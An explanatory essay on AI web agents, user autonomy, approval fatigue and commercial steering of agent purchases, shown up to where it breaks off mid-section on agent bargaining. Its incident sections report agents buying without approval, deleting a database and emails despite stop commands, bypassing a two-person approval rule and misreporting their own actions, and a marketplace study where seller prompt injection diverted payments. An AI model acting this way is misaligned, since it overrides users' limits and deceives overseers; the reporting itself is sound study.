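# AI Agents on the Web: Their Users' Autonomy and the Systems They Share

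## What a web agent is, and whose autonomy is at stake

A web agent is software, built on a language model, that carries out a task on websites for a user and chooses its own steps. The user may be a person or an organisation. *Agentic Web* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes how a traveller used to book a flight by visiting travel sites, adjusting filters, comparing fares across several tabs, deciding and paying. With an agent, the traveller states a destination, a weekend and a budget, and the software does the rest. In this account, people remain the "end users" of the web, while agents become "mid users" that move through the pages.

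Every such errand also involves an agent provider, the company that builds or runs the agent, and a site operator, whoever runs a website or online service that the agent visits. Critics worry that users will lose control of decisions that agents make in their name. They also worry about the websites, which other people built and pay for in the expectation that most visitors would be human.

### Products in use in late 2026

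Until the autumn of 2026, web agents were mostly a product for enthusiasts and paying subscribers. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent with a free basic plan, in the United States on 8 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta's viral AI agent can now book travel and shop for you* (2026) reported more than 2.5 million American downloads in the first two weeks, and The Week's *Muse* put the total for the United States and Canada at 11 million by the British launch in November. Downloads are a weak measure of use, since they count installations rather than the tasks people give the agent. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026), each user's Muse has its own virtual computer in the cloud, where it opens a browser, fills in forms and keeps working after the user closes the app.

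OpenAI's *Introducing dots* followed on 29 September. A Dot also runs on a cloud computer with its own browser, and it can connect to more than 4,000 apps, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* reports. When a Dot has no assignment, it searches the user's connected apps for things that might need doing, but OpenAI limits it to reading in that mode, so it cannot send messages or operate the browser. On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots to Plus subscribers worldwide, as announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

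Google has offered agents under several names. The May 2026 version of Google's help page *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* describes an experimental feature for adults in the United States who pay for the AI Ultra plan. Google later made another agent, Tasks in Gemini, much more widely available. *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced on 17 November that it would be free in six countries, and about two weeks later GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini* (2026) reported free access in more than 190 countries and territories, excluding the EU. Google also sells a workplace agent that can act for one employee or a whole team, according to CBS News' *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code* (2026).

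Perplexity, an AI search company, built a browser called Comet, which has a sidebar assistant that reads the open page and acts on it when the user asks (Veríssimo, 2026, *Esqueça o Google*). In September 2026 Perplexity began requiring paid credits for Comet's control of the browser, which annoyed existing subscribers (Cubbins, 2026, *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*). Some users have since sued, alleging that Comet sends Perplexity the full address of every page they visit even after they switch off its access to their browsing history (Engadget, *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*). No court has ruled on the claim, but it points to a general difficulty in controlling an agent. Users rely largely on switches that the provider built, and they cannot easily check what those switches do.

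### How an agent works

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the basic cycle for the model behind a web agent that the company previewed that January. The user types a goal. The software takes a screenshot of the browser and adds it to the model's input, along with any earlier screenshots and actions. The model generates reasoning about the next step and then an action, such as a click at some point on the screen, a scroll or a few typed words. The browser executes the action, and the software takes a screenshot of the changed page. The cycle repeats until the model's output marks the task as complete or calls for input from the user, such as a password or the answer to a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs.

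Some web agents take in a page through screenshots. Google's Project Mariner, which the company shut down on 4 May 2026, relied on them, and this let it work across sites without any special arrangement with their operators, according to Digital Trends' *Google pulls the plug on Project Mariner*. An agent can instead read the page's code (the text and labelled elements from which a browser draws what people see). Code gives exact names for links and form fields, but it can also contain text that no human visitor would notice, including hostile instructions. Some products combine methods. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, used two different browsers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT agent to automate multistep browser tasks* (2025).

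Early agents failed often. In OpenAI's small trials of January 2025, the model correctly entered a list of groceries into a to-do app in ten attempts out of ten but found a suitable house in Seattle in only three. It found a London concert hall in eight attempts out of ten when the prompt gave exact hours and pointed to the site's filters, and in three when the prompt was looser. These scores are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that since late 2025 the main obstacle has been whether websites let agents in, rather than technical ability. But even with better models, a short instruction like the looser concert hall prompt leaves many details open, and somebody or something has to fill them in.

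### One grocery order

Suppose a user in Britain asks a web agent for the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four, costing no more than £40 and delivered on Saturday morning. Providers advertise their agents with errands like this. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) used almost the same request, and in Google DeepMind's *Project Mariner* the agent looks up a family recipe, notes which ingredients are missing and puts them in an online basket.

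The user has chosen the meal, the budget and the day. They have also chosen which accounts the agent may use, perhaps a supermarket login and a payment method. The actions the user has authorised are the agent's delegated scope.

The agent provider made its decisions earlier, for all its users at once. It chose the model and trained it. It may have blocked some sites; OpenAI's January 2025 agent could not open many gambling sites or gun retailers' sites. It may also have made some shops easier to use than others. Meta has arranged for Muse to connect with Ocado, Sainsbury's and others, so a Muse user who doesn't name a supermarket could well end up at one of Meta's partners without having chosen it. Whether that happens in practice is an empirical question.

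Next the agent opens the shop's website, and the site operator decides whether it can continue. Sometimes the operator blocks it by accident. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* reports that Walmart's human-verification checks interrupted Muse while it was shopping, even though Walmart is one of Meta's retail partners. The user then has to finish the task manually.

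If the agent gets in, it searches for miso and picks a product from a list whose order the site operator chose. It finds no mackerel and takes salmon instead. The user gave no instruction about either, so the model's training and the shop's ranking determine both choices, unless the provider has designed the agent to stop and ask. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots* gives a food-ordering example of such a design, in which a Dot fills baskets at several delivery services, estimates taxes and tips, and leaves the choice of dinner to the user.

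At the checkout, all three parties again influence what happens. The provider decides which actions need the user's consent, and Meta and Google say their agents ask before a purchase. The site operator decides what its checkout will accept. Shopify's tools, for example, let compatible agents submit an order after the buyer confirms it, but return control to the buyer where the shop requires authentication. The user then approves or rejects the basket, though approval gives users little control if they have stopped reading what it covers.

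### Agents, crawlers and scripts

Web agents are a small part of the long history of automated visitors to websites. A crawler collects pages in bulk to build a search index or train an AI model, and no particular person is waiting for any one page. A simple script follows instructions a programmer fixed in advance. A script that checks the price of one brand of rice every hour does only that, and it will probably break when the shop redesigns the page.

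Pattison and colleagues rest much of their case on this contrast. Older bots, they write, performed a single function deterministically, whereas agents can weigh options and adapt to what they find. They admit that the distinction is not sharp, since an agent looking for a restaurant may scrape reviews from many pages, or start a second agent to do it, and may work faster than any person could. Their argument depends more on the fact that an agent *can* be limited to tasks that its user would be able and entitled to perform personally. Whether an agent is limited in this way depends on how somebody has configured it, which a site operator cannot directly see from incoming traffic.

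Some tools that operators use do distinguish users' agents from other bots. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, lets its customers set separate rules for search crawlers, AI training bots and agents acting for users. Engadget reports that since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare's default for new domains has allowed search crawlers on all pages but blocked both training bots and users' agents from pages that carry advertisements. Site owners can change this setting.

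The older tool is robots.txt, a text file in which a site operator lists automated programs by name and, for each, the parts of the site that are off limits. Compliance is voluntary. Pattison and colleagues write that before 2024, this convention governed automated access together with technical filters that looked for signs of a machine, such as requests arriving faster than a person could make them. They say that most scrapers respected the file and still do, but that some early AI programs disregarded it. The convention suits agents poorly even when everyone acts in good faith, because it relies on programs identifying themselves by name, and an agent may arrive through an ordinary browser, logged in as its user.

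### Three things that people call autonomy

Yang and colleagues define the agentic web by its "autonomous software agents". Pattison and colleagues hope that agents will enhance "their users' autonomy". Greater autonomy for agents does not necessarily bring greater autonomy for their users, or vice versa.

A user's autonomy is the capacity to decide their own affairs by their own standards. Site operators have autonomy in the same sense. A shop, a newspaper or a volunteer encyclopedia decides whom it serves and on what terms. Amazon appealed to this idea when it blocked Muse in September 2026. Its spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that outside applications should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". When engineers call an *agent* autonomous, they usually mean only that it acts without human supervision. "Independence" is a better word for this, because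 even a thermostat acts without supervision, and it has no affairs of its own to decide.

The user's autonomy can conflict with the site operator's. Pattison and colleagues hold that anyone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be free to use it through an authorised agent, because the agent is only exercising the user's right. An operator can reply that running a service includes deciding how people may access it. The legal and moral dispute over blocking agents depends largely on which view is right.

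An agent that acts more independently can give its user more autonomy. Muse can reorder a user's usual groceries through a connected account, and Google lets users schedule recurring tasks. Suppose a nurse on night shifts sets up a grocery order for every Friday, with a limit of £80 and nothing containing nuts. The agent follows her rules and places each order without asking, which frees an evening for her. She has more control over her own life than she would if the agent rang her at work about each substitution.

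Suppose that she goes on holiday, forgets the order and is on a plane on Friday. Google warns on its help page that when a scheduled action runs while the user is offline, the user may be unable to stop Gemini from completing an unintended task. If the provider requires no confirmation for that purchase, the food arrives at an empty house. The agent is as independent as it was the week before, but the standing instruction no longer matches what she wants, and she has no way to intervene. The same problem can also develop slowly. After a year of automatic orders, her "usual shop" may reflect the agent's past substitutions more than her own choices.

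Delegation is therefore not in itself a loss of autonomy, and Pattison and colleagues make a good case that it can be a gain. Wealthy people have long had brokers, lawyers and personal assistants, and agents might extend that kind of help to everyone else. They also object to comparing agents with an imaginary neutral web, since sites already steer their visitors' attention for profit. Both points seem right, but they apply to agents acting "scrupulously in their principals' interest", and Pattison and colleagues do not show that the agents now on sale behave that way.

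### What agents share with everyone else

The grocery order also relies on shared structures that belong to neither the user nor the provider. A shared structure is a resource, institution or convention that many parties rely on and none can replace alone. Agents put pressure on four kinds of shared structure.

*Capacity* means servers and bandwidth. An agent that compares prices for a jar of miso at five supermarkets loads pages at all five and buys from one. A person could do the same, but few would bother for such a small purchase.

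*Funding* is the income that keeps pages available, which for many free sites comes from advertising. The agent may take a breakfast recipe from such a site without anyone seeing the advertisements. The agent's provider, meanwhile, may earn money. The Week reports that Meta's long-term plan is to take a small fee on everything people buy through Muse.

In *human review*, people, often volunteers, check what others submit, such as edits to an encyclopedia or bug reports for free software. An agent can produce a submission in seconds, but the reviewer still needs as long as before to tell whether it is any good.

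*Conventions of trust* are the expectations that let strangers deal with each other without checking everything. Examples are robots.txt, the expectation that a product review comes from somebody who has used the product, and the expectation that a visitor does not disguise what it is. Amazon's complaint about Muse partly concerned a convention of this kind, since it alleged that the agent had not identified itself as an AI agent.

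In each case the harm can be an externality, meaning that it falls on people who did not choose it and are not compensated for it. A single breakfast order does almost no harm. The user sees only their own order and has no reason to think about the total, which depends on how many agents there are and how their providers have built them. Some of the four kinds of harm are also easier to measure than others. Extra traffic appears in server logs and lost advertising revenue in a site's accounts, but volunteers seldom record the hours they spend on review, and a convention can weaken for some time before anyone measures it.

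## Why approving an agent's steps can stop working as control

After a web agent fills a grocery basket, it usually stops and asks the user to approve the order. The user sees a short summary, perhaps "14 items, £38.20, Saturday 9–10 am", and taps a button. The agent then pays and moves on to the next step, which may also need approval. Providers rely heavily on this approval loop to keep users in charge, and it works well enough for a single basket.

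The loop gives the user control only if they would refuse a bad request. For that, the summary has to include whatever is wrong (the one above leaves out that salmon has replaced the mackerel), and the user has to read it. They also have to keep track of what the agent has done and know enough about the task to recognise a mistake. All of this gets harder as the number of requests grows. After approving many requests, users tend to stop examining them, which is called approval fatigue.

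### How much protection an inattentive user gets

Some invented figures show how much depends on attention. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests over a few months, and each has a 1% chance of being harmful, independently of the others. A harmful one might send the order to an old address or start a subscription the user didn't want. If the user catches a share *c* of the harmful requests, the chance that at least one slips through is

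1 − (1 − 0.01 × (1 − *c*))¹⁰⁰

This comes to about 10% for a user who catches 90% of them, about 50% for a user who catches 30%, and 63% for a user who approves everything unread. The user who catches 30% still has to answer all 100 requests for a fairly small reduction.

The share of requests that a user approves would barely show whether they had read them. A perfect reviewer would approve about 99 of the 100, and somebody who never read any would approve all of them. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of its permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign that many of them click by reflex. But most of those prompts probably concerned harmless commands, so careful users would approve nearly all of them too. The rejection rate for Claude Code's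 *plans*, 39%, is more informative. Users seem to look at plans more closely than at single commands, although rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for changes.

Anthropic also measured attention more directly in a coding study with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. Partway through each session, it replaced an ordinary permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. In the invented example, a catch rate of 13.6% would leave a 58% chance that something harmful gets through, and a rate of 5% would leave a 62% chance, almost the same as with no review.

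Anthropic published these results to justify a product change. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans have by default sent the agent's actions to an automated classifier instead of asking the user. The testers also had less at stake than ordinary users, because they were working in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, so people guarding their own files or money might do better. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Simon Willison, who blogs about AI tools, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that the classifier is better than constant approval, but points out that it still missed the other 11%.

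Evidence from tasks closer to those of web agents is less extreme. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited American adults from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day. The assistant took 18 actions involving email, travel, purchases and personal data, and seven of them went beyond what the user had asked for. In one of the three permission designs Yan compared, 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They approved 96 of the 238 requests that overstepped the task, or 40%. Twelve of the 34 let the assistant read private messages, and seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

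Many of the requests looked helpful, which explains this better than fatigue does. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, a call nobody had asked for but few would mind. Fatigue can't explain much, because sessions averaged about 11 minutes and participants in this group spent roughly eight seconds on each request. Some participants presumably decided they did want the $12 travel insurance, so the 40% includes choices that weren't mistakes. The simulation also put no real bank account or inbox at risk. Still, participants under all three designs reported feeling highly in control, including the group that let the most overreach through, so users' sense of control is weak evidence that they have it.

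### Why people stop reading

Approval requests can be too frequent or too uninformative for users to review properly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents that act on users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, which people accept because they could otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the request. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

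A user who approves a web agent's request to "continue to checkout" may also be approving something the request doesn't mention, such as insurance added by a pre-ticked box. Some sites design their pages to mislead, and the agent's summary may repeat what the page claims. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) noted that the earlier oversight research it reviewed had not examined how people supervise agents on deceptive pages.

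Many users respond to frequent approval requests by turning them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission checks bypassed. About half of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and many of these rules are broad enough to let almost anything run.

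People who keep approval requests switched on can gradually stop paying attention without noticing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a formative study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, in which participants could describe reduced oversight but might not recognise it as it happened. Refusing a request doesn't always restore the user's control either. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, refused several requests, but the agent continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit they had tried to set.

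### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer": supervising an automated system wears away the attention and skill that good supervision needs. On their account, badly written approval prompts are not the root of the problem. Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no new measurements.

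They argue that the user has to both get the task done and check the agent, which produces plans, actions and results faster than anyone can review them. Under that load, people fall back on quick judgements. They accept automated suggestions even when these are wrong, which psychologists call automation bias, and they agree more readily with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. Because the agent does the work, the user loses track of its progress and, over time, gets out of practice. This leaves the user poorly prepared to step in when something goes badly wrong.

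Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an "irony of automation". As Mitchell and colleagues summarise her paper, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness decline, so the operator is least prepared to intervene when it matters most.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop, specific to AI, that could weaken users' control further. Companies commonly train models on human feedback and often judge deployed agents by how users respond to them. Tired users approve steps quickly, especially when the agent's explanation reads smoothly. If the company counts those approvals as successes, training can favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which give later users even less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and report no measurements of it in a deployed agent.

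The claims about lost awareness come mainly from older automation research, including work by Endsley and Kiris in 1995 on "out-of-the-loop" operators and a 2013 study of boredom among people supervising several unmanned vehicles. Operators like these supervise a system with a fairly fixed job. Someone who sends an agent shopping is in a different position, and may never have had much skill at tasks such as comparing delivery slots.

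Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for the loss of skill comes largely from uses of AI that involve no agent. They cite an observational study of doctors who performed colonoscopies with AI assistance, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also cite Sharma and colleagues, who studied real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and described patterns of disempowerment in which users' beliefs, values or actions became less well aligned with reality while the users rated the conversations favourably. This matters for approval because it suggests that satisfied users may have stopped exercising their own judgement. But the study covered only chat, and nobody has shown that approving a series of purchases has a similar effect.

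The evidence about agents comes mostly from programmers. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. Mitchell and colleagues draw on these interviews for several of their points, but Passi is an author of both papers, so the interviews are not fully independent support. Some developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, or assumed that code was correct once it had passed its tests. Interviews can show that such shortcuts exist, but not how common they are or whether anyone's skill declined. Developers also supervised more actively, by setting limits in advance, planning jointly with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the results afterwards.

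Of these claims, the one that people pay less attention as a long session goes on has the most direct support, which comes from Anthropic's experiment. The claim that people lose skills over months of using agents is still based on analogy.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action in the middle of a plan. They also say that agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt in time, but better agents may also make fewer mistakes that need catching. They counter that better reasoning can make some errors more common, citing research in which it made models more likely to invent tools or misuse real ones.

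### What users and incident databases report

Two studies from late 2026 catalogued failures that people had already reported. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) gathered 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026, and looked for cases in which an agent had carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect. They developed 23 categories of failure, partly by hand, and then used a language model to classify the posts. The model found 6,623 instances of these failures in 4,367 posts.

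The largest group of reports, at 29%, described agents that ran on without progress, wasted resources or stopped too early. Another 27% described agents that ignored instructions or departed from what the user expected, including plans the user had approved. About 16% concerned the limits of the agent's authority. Of these, 276 described an agent taking a consequential step without asking, and 81 described one asking when it should have proceeded. Users complained more than three times as often about missing requests as about needless ones. This ratio is a reason not to assume that people simply want fewer interruptions, although users may find needless requests too dull to post about.

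Misrepresentation accounted for 17% of the instances, including 679 reports of agents that misreported their own actions. This group is a particular problem for the approval loop because a user who relies on the agent's own account can read it carefully and still approve the wrong thing.

These shares are not failure rates, because people post about what annoys them and much of the discussion was about coding. Mittal and colleagues also checked the classifier against human judgements of 95 posts. When it flagged a failure, it was nearly always right (a precision of 0.95), but it missed about a third of the failures people found.

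The same researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users of agents, 45% of whom worked in software engineering. Each participant read scenarios for five of the categories, so each category had 14 to 17 raters. The failures that participants rated as more severe also tended to be the ones they thought were harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). These were estimates, and the researchers did not test whether participants would notice the failures. Only one of 14 raters had experienced an agent exposing private information, which could mean that such leaks are rare or that users seldom see them. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and were more willing to delegate again, perhaps because they had learned how to handle it or had just got used to it.

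In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) screened 950 candidates from 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents. They kept 695 incidents and identified 12 kinds of failure. In 453 of the incidents, a person was involved in each contribution the system made, while in the other 242 the system proceeded by itself between the points where a person was involved. They call this a difference in autonomy, meaning the system's independence. One incident can appear in several rows of the table.

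| Kind of failure | All incidents | Person involved at each step | System acting between check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| System went beyond what the user had delegated | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| Origin of information unclear | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| Error unnoticed until it had affected later actions or people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| User unaware of dealing with an AI, or of its role | 88 | 63 | 25 |
| User unable to pause, redirect or limit the system easily | 81 | 45 | 36 |
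| Problem visible, but no time to intervene | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Behaviour drifted over repeated use | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| Unhealthy emotional or cognitive dependency | 54 | 49 | 5 |
| Authority gradually extended beyond its purpose | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| Attempt to stop the system or hand over control failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| No effective way to repair the damage | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| User unable to see what the system was doing | 38 | 19 | 19 |

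Of the 60 incidents that left no time to intervene, 54 involved the more independent systems. In one of them, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences between the counts, because the databases contain only publicly reported incidents. Also, many of the less independent systems were companion chatbots or voice assistants, which have little in common with an agent that shops online.

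In one incident involving a web agent, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. Instead of listing the options, it bought a dozen through Instacart for about $31, in his words "all on its own". Operator never asked him to approve the purchase, so reading its requests carefully would not have helped him prevent it.

Even a sound approval rule can also fail if an agent acquires the authority of someone who is supposed to enforce it. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's Kiro coding agent inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes to live systems. It then took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

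### When approving less is reasonable

This doesn't mean users should read every request. Reading takes time, and the more reliable the agent, the fewer mistakes it catches. If the wrong jar of miso costs £3 and the shop will refund it, nobody should spend half an hour a month guarding against it. For the nurse with a standing Friday order, the benefit of using an agent is not having to check. *Looks Fine to Me*, which warns about lapses in oversight, concedes that checking every action becomes unnecessary and burdensome as agents improve.

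Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed usage data supporting this reply. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting. On this view, oversight requires being in a position to intervene when it matters, but not approving every action.

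Users who step in can improve an agent's work as well as prevent harm. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer, cites earlier research in which people and agents performed better together.

Anthropic's reading is plausible, but an interruption isn't always a sign of vigilance. When the company had Claude classify the reasons for interruptions, Claude attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% to users having received enough help to continue alone. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to stay, so the comparison may partly reflect two different groups. And because Claude Code asks for approval by default, some of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect people changing that setting once they know the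 product.

Anthropic also looked at actions that other companies' agents took through its models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, which is a reason to check them lightly. But nearly half of this activity was software engineering, where people can often undo a change. A web agent that sends messages and spends money may take irreversible actions more often. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones.

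Interrupting also depends on a stop command that works. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, an alignment director at Meta repeatedly told an agent from her phone to stop deleting her emails. The agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 by the time she reached her computer and ended the process.

Researchers need more than approval rates to tell warranted trust from fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or the need to keep moving. Users who trust an agent for good reason should still catch most serious mistakes, even if they let minor ones pass. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to see whether people notice them, a method already used in airport baggage screening. They also suggest checking whether people take longer over complicated requests and ask for more information when more is at stake. A user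 with well-founded trust would take longer over a bank transfer than over the miso, while a worn-out user would probably treat both alike.

Even with Anthropic's planted commands, it is not entirely clear why refusals fell as sessions went on. Testers may have tired, but a tester who had seen 50 harmless prompts also had some reason to expect the next one to be harmless. A rest break could help separate the two explanations. If people caught more errors after a break, without learning anything new about the agent, tiredness was probably to blame. If they became alert again only on hearing that a different agent had taken over, they had been relying on the first agent's record. None of these studies made that comparison, or planted errors among the approval requests shown to people using a web agent with their own accounts and money.

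## How an agent's choices can be steered away from its user's wishes

Even users who read every approval request carefully see only what the agent has brought them. The agent may have passed over dozens of other products before filling the basket, and other people may have influenced its choice. Shops and sellers can present their goods in ways that sway the agent, and the agent's provider may earn more from some purchases than from others. If the user's request was vague, the agent also has to fill the gaps with its model's habitual preferences or with stored information about the user, which may be out of date.

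Shops also steer people who browse for themselves, by ranking products for profit and selling the best positions to advertisers. An agent therefore reduces its user's autonomy only if it adds to this influence or makes it harder to resist. It could also weaken this influence, for instance by ignoring advertisements that would have tempted a person.

### How shops and sellers influence an agent

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop. Each page showed eight products of one type, such as toothpaste or fitness watches, in two rows of four. The agent received a screenshot and an instruction to pick something that would suit a typical person. For each product type, the researchers made 500 versions of the page, shuffling the positions, varying the prices and ratings, and adding labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random.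 Because the labels were random, the researchers could separate their effect on the agent's choices from the effect of product quality.

In tests, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all chose products in the top row more often than equivalent ones below, but they favoured different columns. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right-hand corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. The table shows how other changes affected how often the agent picked a product that it would otherwise have picked 10% of the time.

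| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

These figures come from a standard model of choice, in which each product *j* has a score *U* that adds up the effects of its price, rating, position and labels. The chance that the agent picks it is

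P(*j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*U*ₖ)

where the sum covers all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label adds 1.06 to the score, while the price enters as −1.62 times its logarithm. The seller can therefore multiply the price by exp(1.06 / 1.62), or about 1.92, before the label's advantage disappears. On this estimate a £3 tube of toothpaste with the label would sell as well at about £5.75. That stretches the results somewhat, since the researchers kept their price changes small enough not to transform the market.

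The agents discounted advertising, which is good for their users, but they put a lot of trust in the shop's badge. The badge meant nothing in the experiment. On a real site it may indicate quality, so trusting it is not foolish, but the shop still decides which products get it.

Sellers can also tailor product descriptions to the agent. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing any features. The rewrite made no statistically significant difference in three-quarters of the combinations of product type and model. Gains still averaged 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model, and one phone cover gained 23.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

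Users can counter some of this steering with explicit instructions. When users specified a budget, colour or brand, the newest models almost always followed it. Telling the agent to prioritise price made it more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge. Telling it to ignore a product's position barely reduced its position bias, which remained even when the agent received a plain text list instead of a web page. Agents also made mistakes unrelated to persuasion. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time.

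Allouah and colleagues did not run the experiment with human shoppers, but they point out that people also favour products with high rankings and badges, and that the agents' sensitivity to price was broadly similar to published estimates for people. However, human shoppers vary, whereas everyone who uses the same model is subject to the same biases. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring products in the bottom row to favouring those in the top row. An update like that can redirect the purchases of all an agent's users at once, even if their own preferences have not changed.

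All three models date from 2025, but later work has found the same general pattern. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also measured how large a price premium various marketing cues could offset. It found that agents responded to some cues and not others, in a pattern that differed from that of human shoppers, and that they strongly favoured whichever option came first.

### Dishonest sellers and hasty agents

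*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Bansal, Hua and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, simulates a market in which the sellers have agents too. A customer's agent looks for a restaurant or contractor that meets the customer's requirements, asks the businesses' agents about prices and amenities, and pays for an order. The researchers made some businesses cheat in their descriptions by claiming fake awards, inventing satisfied customers or warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Some planted text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent, a technique called prompt injection.

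Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted virtually all of the sellers' tricks. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although the more aggressive prompt injections had some success with Gemini in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, prompt injection often diverted every payment to the dishonest seller. Users' protection from dishonest sellers therefore depends heavily on which model their provider chose. The tricks were all in the text of the descriptions, so the results provide little evidence about deceptive page design, such as pre-ticked boxes.

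With every model, agents favored the first offer they received, accepting it between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never accepting the third. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, though the smallest advantage, when GPT-4.1 was hiring a contractor, was 4.5-fold. Taking the first offer doesn't hurt the user if the offers are equally good. But if agents always take it, a restaurant gains more from replying faster than from offering better or cheaper food.

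In the same experiments, when the number of search results rose from three to 100, the value customers got from their orders, minus the price, fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses on the longer list. These results cast doubt on the idea that agents serve users better because they can compare more options than a person would.

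Agents did much better when the search gave them the three businesses that best matched the request, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash coming close to the best possible result. Even with ordinary search, the commercial models did better than a simple rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes, because they asked about things like parking that the rule ignored. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also showed almost no preference for businesses near the top of the search results, although both had favoured the top row in Allouah and colleagues' shop. Position bias seems to depend on the task as well as the model. An agent that can question several sellers before it decides may have less reason to rely on the order in which they are listed.

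### Weaker agents get worse deals

Most online shops have fixed prices, but an agent that talks to sellers can haggle. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with one another over real electronics, vehicles and properties. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and had a budget. The seller's agent also had an estimate of the wholesale cost. The models were OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and two sizes of Qwen2.5.

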